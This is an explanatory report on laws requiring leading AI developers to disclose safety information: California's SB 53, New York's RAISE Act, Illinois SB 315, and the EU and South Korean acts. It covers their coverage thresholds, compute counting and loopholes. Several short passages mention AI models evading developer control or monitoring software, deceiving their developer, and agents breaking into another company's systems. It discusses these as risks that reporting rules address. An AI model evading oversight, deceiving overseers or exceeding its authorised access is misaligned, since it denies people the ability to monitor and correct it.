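# Mandatory safety and security disclosure for leading AI developers: what the law requires and who it covers

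## What AI disclosure duties are for and which laws impose them

An AI disclosure duty legally requires the developer of an AI model to tell someone outside the company what the model can do, what severe harm it might cause, how the company guards against that harm, or what has already gone wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first law in the United States to create such duties specifically for developers of the most capable models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union and South Korea have laws that are designed differently. In all five jurisdictions, the heaviest duties fall on the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models.

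The three state laws deal with *catastrophic risk*, which they define in nearly the same words. California's statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. These laws do not cover biased answers, copied text or lost jobs, however serious.

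### Why governments ask for disclosure

A developer knows things about its model that outsiders cannot easily find out. Its staff chose the training data, tested the model before release, and can watch what employees and customers do with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. Much of the evidence of danger it cites came from the companies themselves. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. No American law required either company to publish this, and officials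 would have had little evidence of these risks if the companies had not done so.

General business law requires disclosure of only some AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) reviewed the federal rules in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters article from September, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak, no injured consumer and no effect on investors, may have no clear federal obligation to tell anyone.

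Lawmakers also have a problem of timing, which Bommasani and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report. Rules made early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if lawmakers wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave no time to respond. Disclosure duties are meant to ease the dilemma by producing the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that because companies hold much of the expertise, SB 53 leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims.

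I find it useful to separate two parts of this argument.

Gathering evidence is worthwhile whether catastrophe is likely or remote, because good disclosures would help show which it is. Trusting companies to supply that evidence is harder to justify, because each company writes its own account and has reasons to make it flattering. Bommasani and colleagues point to tobacco firms, which suppressed independent research, and to energy firms, whose internal documents recorded climate risks. Both cases show that the public can stay uninformed for a long time when only the seller has the data. The cases are not evidence that AI developers are hiding anything, and Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency.

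The leading developers published safety policies before any law required them to. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings that open SB 53, but added that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. The statute also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The state does not choose the tests or safeguards, but those a developer writes into its framework become binding.

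### Weights, compute, post-training and internal use

The laws describe models using terms from AI development. Each of these models is a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*. During training, computers feed the model data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model or remove its safeguards without the developer's help. A safety framework therefore has to cover the protection of unreleased weights from theft by both insiders and outsiders.

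*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, one chip would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. Lawmakers use compute because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

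*Post-training* is further training of an existing model. A developer might fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Post-training can make a model much more capable, so the state laws add its computing operations to those of the original training run.

*Internal use* means the developer's own use of a model, including in the months before customers get access. Employees may let a new model write code or run experiments with access to company systems. The three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally does not trigger the public report required at deployment. Large developers must still explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around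 oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of those risks.

### Who receives the information

Four groups can use what a developer discloses: the public, a regulator that keeps the material confidential, other developers, and outside auditors. A document that suits one group may be useless to another, or dangerous to share with them.

Developers publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. Researchers, customers and journalists can use these documents to compare companies and notice when one breaks a promise. People who want to misuse a model can read them too, which is one reason the laws let developers redact passages to protect security or trade secrets.

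Regulators receive reports of critical safety incidents and the summaries on internal use. California exempts both from its public records act, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts them from New York's. Confidentiality lets a company be frank, but outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator did anything. The public is entitled only to an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

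The three state laws do the least for other developers. None requires a company that finds a dangerous flaw to warn a rival whose model may share it. Competitors can read little beyond the public documents and annual summaries. New York's regulator may consider adding rules on "sharing plans and protocols", which could eventually fill part of this gap. Auditors have a statutory role only in Illinois, where they will see unredacted documents from 2028.

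Suppose a developer finds that a model evaded the company's monitoring software while employees were using it in-house. Under California's law, the public can read how the company says it handles such risks, but not a report of this event, and rival developers may not be told about it either. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk involved, it sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within three months. The office gets an incident report much sooner if the model deceived the company in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

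### From a federal order to three state laws

The federal government acted first, in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found. These reports went only to the government. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

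California had meanwhile considered a much stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down and to adopt safety protocols before training began. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the bill also included annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties tied to the cost of a model's training compute. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics also attacked its new liability for harms and its identity checks on cloud customers. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise him on what to do instead.

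Their working group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. It endorsed no bill. It recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, under the motto "trust but verify". Wiener's new bill, SB 53, drew on those principles, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. (Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report as well as of two later accounts of the law, so their agreement about its logic is not independent confirmation.)

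New York legislators, like California's, started with rules about what a company may build or release and ended with rules about what it must disclose. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version omits the ban, and most of its definitions match California's.

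New York and Illinois have adopted some of the requirements that California dropped. Both states use the 72-hour deadline. Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, is also the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### The laws in December 2026

| Law | In effect from | Regulator | Published | Sent to the government |
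|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general enforces | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership |
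| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the attorney general enforces | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025 for general-purpose models; fines on their developers from August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Summary of the content used for training | Notice of models with "systemic risk"; serious incidents; technical documentation on request |
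| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 22, 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Notices to users; labels on AI-generated content | Results of risk management for the largest models |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws a de facto national standard, because the companies they cover operate in all three states and across the country. That seems right for the core documents, since one carefully written framework and one carefully written transparency report should satisfy all three laws. But New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its major owners and contact people, which California does not require. New York's new office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced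 a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

The European act requires disclosure mainly to the regulator rather than the public. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The act also requires developers to give some information to businesses that build products on their models, whereas under the American laws those businesses rely on the public documents. South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's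 life and to submit the results to the ministry. The European Commission proposed amendments to its act in November 2025, and the Korean law leaves much detail to a presidential decree, so developers should check the current official texts before relying on a date or duty in either law.

### What Congress might add

Congress had passed no equivalent of the state laws by September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella described the bills before it. One would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", and it is aimed at alarming behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, which existing federal law does not cover. Senators were also considering legislation that would go beyond disclosure by requiring companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems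 from causing harm. One proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence of those precautions under a "duty of care" standard.

A federal law could displace some state duties even if Congress did not expressly override them. California and New York let their regulators designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state's. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal rule must also require independent audits. Illinois's law is the only current American law that requires such audits.

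## Counting compute and revenue to decide who is covered

California and New York classify developers by training compute and revenue. A company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more obligations. The EU's AI Act starts from compute alone, with a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations.

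The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to "foundation models", so a developer should check that its model is one before counting compute or revenue. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather is not covered, however much compute it took to train.

### Estimating training compute

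A developer can estimate compute from the model or from the hardware. It should do both, because the estimates rest on different records, and a large gap between them means one of the records is wrong.

The estimate from the model multiplies three numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula uses the number of parameters in that fraction.

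Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, arrives at the same figure.

The estimate from the hardware is:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

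Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, which is reduced by the time they spend waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each would together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would pass the EU's threshold in just under three days and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. At 30% utilisation, they would perform only 7.5 × 10^25 operations in the same 29 days. A developer near a threshold therefore needs to measure utilisation from its logs, because a guess that is ten percentage points off can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the law applies.

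Number precision and repeated calculations can also change the total. Chips usually run faster on less precise numbers, and the statute counts "integer or floating-point operations" without weighting them by precision, so the peak speed in the formula has to match the number format used in the run. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. That can add about two operations per parameter per token, raising the 6 in the first formula to 8. A run that the first formula puts at 8 × 10^25 operations would then have used almost 1.07 × 10^26. The statute has no rule about repeated calculations, but it uses the phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power", and the chips did perform those operations, so the cautious course is to count them.

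Outsiders have a much harder time counting compute. When a company publishes neither the model's size nor details of the hardware, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. To check the method, it hid the known values one at a time and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI reasoned from the likely size of related models and estimated 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The state threshold falls inside that range. A journalist or a rival can often show that a company is probably over a threshold, but when a model is close to it, only the developer and whoever runs the data centre can know.

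### Adding post-training

SB 53 also counts compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's law uses nearly the same wording, and the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that post-training can therefore put a model over the threshold even if the original training run did not. A model trained with 8.5 × 10^25 operations, plus another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, is a frontier model because its total is 1.05 × 10^26.

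Reinforcement learning uses computing in two steps. The model first generates many attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. The developer then uses some of those attempts to adjust the weights. An estimate that applies the factor of 6 to the second step and leaves out the first could miss a large part of the total. The statute counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both steps.

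The text leaves at least three other questions open.

*Synthetic data.* Developers increasingly train models on text that another model wrote. Generating that text takes compute, sometimes a lot, and the statute doesn't settle whether this compute counts toward the new model's total. Bommasani and colleagues listed large-scale synthetic data among the practices that complicate counting compute.

*Discarded runs.* A developer may run hundreds of small experiments before the main run, or abandon a large run halfway. The statute counts "the original training run", in the singular, which suggests that separate experiments don't count. But a company can become a frontier developer just by starting a run if it "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations therefore has duties from the first day. It is unclear whether those duties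 end if the company abandons the run at 3 × 10^25.

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models that another company trained. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) concludes that the statute probably counts the base model's compute toward the fine-tuner's total. Airbnb, for example, makes extensive use of Alibaba's Qwen models. If it fine-tuned a large enough one for customer service, it might become a frontier developer, though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. It might not be able to find out whether it had, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used for Qwen. If the base model's compute does not count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build products with near-frontier abilities on open-weight models without having any duties under the law.

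The wording gives some support to a narrower reading than Curl's. The statute defines a *frontier model* by total compute, but a *frontier developer* is a person who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" the required amount. A company that used 10^22 operations for fine-tuning has not itself used 10^26. However, the statute defines the required amount by reference to the rule for models, which counts the original training run, so the wider reading is also possible. The narrower one seems better, since otherwise the words about what the person has used would add nothing. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, but California's vetoed SB 1047 did. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at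 least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Until a court or the Legislature settles these points, a developer near the threshold would benefit from keeping separate records of the compute used for the base run, later training, generated attempts, synthetic data and abandoned runs. It can then work out whether the law covers it under each reading, and show the attorney general how it did so.

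### Applying the revenue test

The revenue test needs three facts: who the affiliates are, what they all earned, and in which year.

An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $40 million in sales is a large frontier developer if its parent company has $3 billion in sales. An investor with a big stake but no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count. SB 53 does not define control, so a laboratory whose largest backer has board seats and veto rights needs legal advice on this point most.

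The test counts gross revenue from every source, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales count in full, and a company's losses don't reduce its total. It covers the preceding calendar year, which may differ from the company's accounting year, so a company's status can change each January. For example, a developer that first sells a model in March 2027 and takes in $700 million by December has the lighter duties for the rest of 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028.

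New York copied the revenue test but added its own limits. Its law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research, as well as Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. California has no comparable exemptions, according to Cooley.

### Two hard cases

*A start-up has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and has no revenue.* This is plausible. The training run would cost a little over $400 million using chips like those in the example above, rented at an assumed $2 an hour each, and investors might well provide that much before the company has a product to sell.

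The start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, unless a richer company controls it. Under California's law it must report critical safety incidents, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for raising serious concerns. When it releases the model, it must publish a short transparency report with the release date, the languages, the intended uses and similar basic facts. It does not have to produce a safety framework, an account of its risk assessments or summaries on internal use. A company with no revenue may not have released anything, and then it does not have to publish a transparency report either. Its staff could be using a model three times over the compute threshold every day without the company publishing anything about it. The Act's civil penalties do not apply to the start-up, because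 the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

A firm with $600 million in revenue that has trained a model using 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer, and neither state's law requires anything of it. The same model is at nine times the EU's compute threshold.

If the firm uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, however, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the firm goes from having no duties to having all of them at once, because it has already passed the revenue test. It may even be covered already. If it planned from the start to take the model past 10^26 operations, it became a large frontier developer when training began, and its planning documents would be the evidence of that plan.

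The start-up's model took more than three times as much compute as the other firm's, yet the other firm is one modest training run away from much heavier duties. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply but has little to do with how dangerous its model is, so a start-up with low revenue can have the more dangerous model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute and revenue

Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of test that a law might use and gave an example of each from another field. They asked when a developer can learn the result, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it.

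| What the test measures | Example from another field | When a developer can know | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company: staff or revenue | Exemption from some injury records for firms with up to 10 employees | From its own accounts, before training | Generally undesirable when used in a generic form |
| The cost of the model: compute or money | Clean Air Act permits above 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate | Compute is the best of this kind, but only as a first filter |
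| The model: results on tests of risk | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After development | Promising, but it is uncertain which tests to trust |
| The impact: number and type of users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

With a compute threshold, developers can know before training whether the law will apply, and so can set up safeguards in time. A threshold based on users is reached only long after training ends. However, compute is harder for outsiders to check. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York law on AI that let each company decide whether it was covered, and as a result most companies did nothing. The same could happen with compute unless data-centre operators keep records that a regulator can obtain.

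They criticized company size most strongly as a test. A small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could themselves look small by headcount. A size test also catches huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 uses company size, but only after the compute test, so a large bank isn't treated as a frontier developer just because of its size. The size test can still miss a small company with an influential model, as the start-up above shows.

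SB 53 relied on compute alone until July 2025. That month, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, cited the warning against using compute by itself and reported that Senator Wiener had agreed to add a revenue test of $100 million to spare start-ups. The figure came from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. In September, the committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed an increase to $500 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It gave no evidence that companies with revenue between the two figures pose less risk. The new figure looks like the outcome of a negotiation, and drafters of similar laws could reasonably choose another.

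The September version also created the two tiers. Together, the changes exempted frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties and applied the lighter duties to those below $100 million, which would have had no duties under the July amendments.

New York's original law instead applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A frontier model had to have used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, unless the developer had distilled it from another frontier model. The 2026 amendments replaced the spending tests with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Cooley presents most of the changes as alignment with California, which is a good reason in itself because a developer can now do one calculation for both states.

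Revenue is also easier to check than compute spending. Companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors, whereas the cost of a training run depends on whether the company rents or owns its chips and, if it owns them, on how it spreads the purchase price over several years of use. But New York's switch to a revenue test excludes the start-up with a $400 million training run, which the original test would have treated as a large developer.

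Some proposals would drop the compute test. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes it, would apply to an organisation that spent at least $100 million in total over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model. On the same assumed chip price, the 9 × 10^25 model cost about $125 million to train. If both companies did their spending within one year, the Michigan bill would cover both. Reason Foundation objects that if five or ten more states invent their own definitions, compliance becomes much harder, even if each definition is sensible.

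A spending test is one way to regulate the whole company instead of its individual models, and there is a fairly good case for doing so. Much of what these laws cover, such as the security of weights, internal governance and the ability of staff to speak up, concerns the company as a whole. Models have also become harder to count, because developers keep training the same one and release it in many versions. California's law already regulates partly at the company level, since a company with one model over the compute threshold must publish a framework that covers its governance and security. But the framework has to apply only to the company's frontier models, so it can leave out ten others trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each.

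It is hard to define which spending counts. A test that counted all research would cover drug companies, and one limited to AI would need a definition that separates work on general-purpose models from work on advertising systems and self-driving cars. Curl's suggestion for the Airbnb problem has the same difficulty. He would count all the compute that went into a model but limit the duties to companies with "a substantial AI development business", which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He admits that this is also ambiguous. His suggestion would also need new legislation, because California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions.

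### Loopholes, cliffs and efficiency gains

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to make a model more capable without adding much to its total training compute. They wrote about President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act before SB 53 existed, so their findings can be used to test how well SB 53 was drafted.

The executive order did not make clear whether compute used for fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain in general performance, of about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training, and they recommended counting it from 15%. SB 53 counts all compute used for fine-tuning, with no minimum.

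A developer can use a finished model to teach a new one, through distillation or related methods. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed for training by up to a factor of ten, so a model that would have taken 5 × 10^26 operations from scratch might take 5 × 10^25. SB 53 doesn't adjust for this, and New York dropped the adjustment it had.

Expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training, saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. SB 53 counts the compute used in both stages, but not the compute saved. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch would count as 9.6 × 10^25 with the smallest saving and 2.9 × 10^25 with the largest, both below the threshold of 10^26.

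None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, although a model can do better by working longer on each one. In the estimates that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually made up for using about 100 times less in training. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer made up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less in training.

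Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these figures are rough, because the experiments behind them were not designed to measure how much training compute a developer could save to stay under a legal threshold. The last technique, having the model think longer, also adds to the cost of every answer, while training is paid for once, so a company serving millions of customers would find it expensive to replace training with longer thinking. That expense is less reassuring for catastrophic risk, because a few very good answers about a weapon might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

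Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports another worry, that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" and companies will avoid requirements by keeping training compute below 10^26 operations or arranging their business to keep revenue under $500 million.

The leading developers seem unlikely to stay under the thresholds just to avoid the law. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A company that stopped at 10^26 operations while its rivals kept to that pace would be training with a fifth of their compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. It would save only the cost of writing some documents and doing what they promise, and the penalty for each violation is at most $1 million. Turning away revenue to stay under $500 million makes even less sense, and the affiliate rule stops a company from getting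 under that limit by splitting itself in two.

The incentive to stay below the compute threshold is more realistic for a company that does not plan to lead the field. If 9 × 10^25 operations are enough for its product, it has good reason to stop there. A laboratory could also license its model to an independent cloud company that records most of the sales, so that only the licence fee counts as the laboratory's revenue. SB 53 does not specifically address such arrangements.

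The hardest objection to answer is that efficiency gains weaken the threshold even if no one tries to avoid it. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. The compute needed would then fall tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), so a developer could match a model that had taken 10^26 operations with only 10^25, well below the state laws' threshold. The 10^26 figure dates from the executive order of October 2023. At the same pace, by December 2026 a developer could match a 10^26 model from that time with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's lower threshold.

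One reply is that the threshold is meant to pick out the leading developers, not to mark a fixed level of danger. New abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, so disclosures about those models give warning of what smaller ones will be able to do a few years later. That is enough if the purpose is to gather evidence, but not if the public needs to know what each company with a dangerous model is doing about it, because by the time smaller models are dangerous, many of the companies that have them will be below the threshold. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, and a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold. The Legislature accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California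 may then need more legislation. Lawmakers can lower the threshold or add a test of what models can do, but either change has drawbacks.

### How many models cross each line

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos used Epoch AI's data to count around 20 models above 10^25 and none known to be above 10^26. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 has since grown to 33, but it runs only to the middle of 2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. The first public model it places above 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 is the only other model on the list with a numerical estimate that reaches above 10^26, and its range also extends below that line. Epoch AI's 2026 summary lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Larger runs may exist, because several developers do not publish their compute, and a fivefold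 yearly trend would imply much larger runs by now.

Grok-3 passed California's threshold seven months before Newsom signed the bill, so Brookings is wrong that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That number is plausible, but the examples omit xAI, which had the model most clearly over the threshold.

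Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects totals for later years from trends in investment, chip performance and the number of notable models. Its middle projection is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. By 2030 the middle projection is 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. These totals leave out unannounced models and count all the versions built on one training run as a single model. California requires a new transparency report for each substantially modified version that a developer releases, so the number of reports could be considerably higher.

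The number of companies should grow more slowly, since each of the leaders trains several models. Each company has one safety framework, so a regulator could probably keep up with the frameworks under any of these projections. Transparency reports come with each release, and keeping up with a few hundred a year would be much more work than the handful California's officials could have expected when the law took effect.

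## Defining coverage by what a model can do

Tests based on compute and revenue miss a small company with a dangerous model, and they will miss more such companies as training becomes more efficient. A legislature could instead base coverage on what models can do. No American state has done this, though the EU has done it in part.

The term "capability threshold" already has another meaning in this field, which is easy to mistake for a coverage test. Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a large frontier developer must describe the thresholds it has chosen for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When a model crosses one, the developer must apply the safeguards it promised for that level, but the law already covered the developer before anyone tested the model. With a capability test for coverage, a legislature or regulator sets the level,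 and the law covers a developer only when its model reaches that level.

Suppose two companies each have a model that can give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. One trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $1 billion in revenue. If its framework sets a threshold at that level of help, SB 53 requires the company to apply the safeguards it wrote down and to summarise its risk assessment when it releases the model. The other company used 4 × 10^25 operations, so SB 53 does not require it to write a framework, test the model or tell anyone what the model can do.

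A legislature could not close this gap by using developers' own risk thresholds to decide whom the law covers, because a company could stay outside the law by setting its threshold high. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define these thresholds, the points at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

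### Four kinds of capability test

The simplest test is a score on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The first version of California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, used a test of this kind. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 model would have in 2024. This accounted for efficiency gains, since a developer that reached the same performance with a tenth of the compute would still be covered. But the clause named no benchmark or score, so a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered. Later amendments removed the clause and added a test of training cost.

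A law could also cover every model that scores within, say, five points of the best known model on an agreed index. This threshold would rise automatically as the field advances, but some older models would no longer be covered when the leader improved, even though they were no less capable. Like a compute threshold, a relative test would therefore provide early evidence from the leading models but miss dangerous models further behind.

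Dangerous-capability evaluations come closest to measuring what the laws address. Testers check whether a model can help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human direction. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank training compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations from the cheapest and least faithful indicator to the most expensive and most faithful. Their tiers concern who may use a model, but the ranking also applies to tests of who must disclose. Even the best evaluation measures ability, which Raman and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for risk. A model that only vetted laboratories can use may pose less risk than a weaker one that anyone can download.

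The fourth method is designation, in which a regulator considers a list of criteria and names the models that the law will cover.

### Designation under the EU's Annex XIII

The EU's AI Act combines a relative test, a compute threshold and designation. A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

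The Commission can also designate a model below the line. It may do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must have regard to seven criteria in Annex XIII of the act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including unusual ones such as biological sequences
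- results on benchmarks and evaluations, taking account of the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth item measures ability directly. The first three describe how the developer made the model and the last two describe how widely it is used, so the Commission could designate a mediocre model largely because many people use it. The annex sets no weights or minimum scores.

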